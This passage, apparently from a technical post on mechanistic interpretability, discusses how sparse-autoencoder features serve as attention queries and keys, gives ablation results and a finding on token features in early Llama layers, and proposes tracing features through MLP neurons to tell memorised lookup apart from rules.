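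where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the head. Ablations supported these predictions. Removing features that the scores identified as specialised queries changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing controls. For features identified as important keys, the ratio was 9 to 37.

Liu and Deng found that in the early layers of Llama, features tied to input tokens sometimes had stronger attention scores than other features. Attention may need the token's identity to decide which positions to read from, which would explain the result, but both a rule and a lookup could use the identity this way. Liu and Deng did not compare memorised text with unseen text, and their attention scores cover only the queries and keys of the next layer. If MLPs work as key-value memories, much of the evidence about lookup would be in the MLPs that read the feature.

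The method could be extended to token-specific features by multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the input weights of each neuron in a later MLP layer. If the features for "river" and "lake" mostly excite the same neurons, later layers probably process the two words similarly. If they excite different neurons, and ablating one word's neurons removes facts about that word but not the other, that would be good evidence that the model stores separate entries for them. The absence of such neurons wouldn't rule out lookup, since the Google DeepMind team isolated the layers that recalled athletes' sports but didn't find a readable entry for each athlete.
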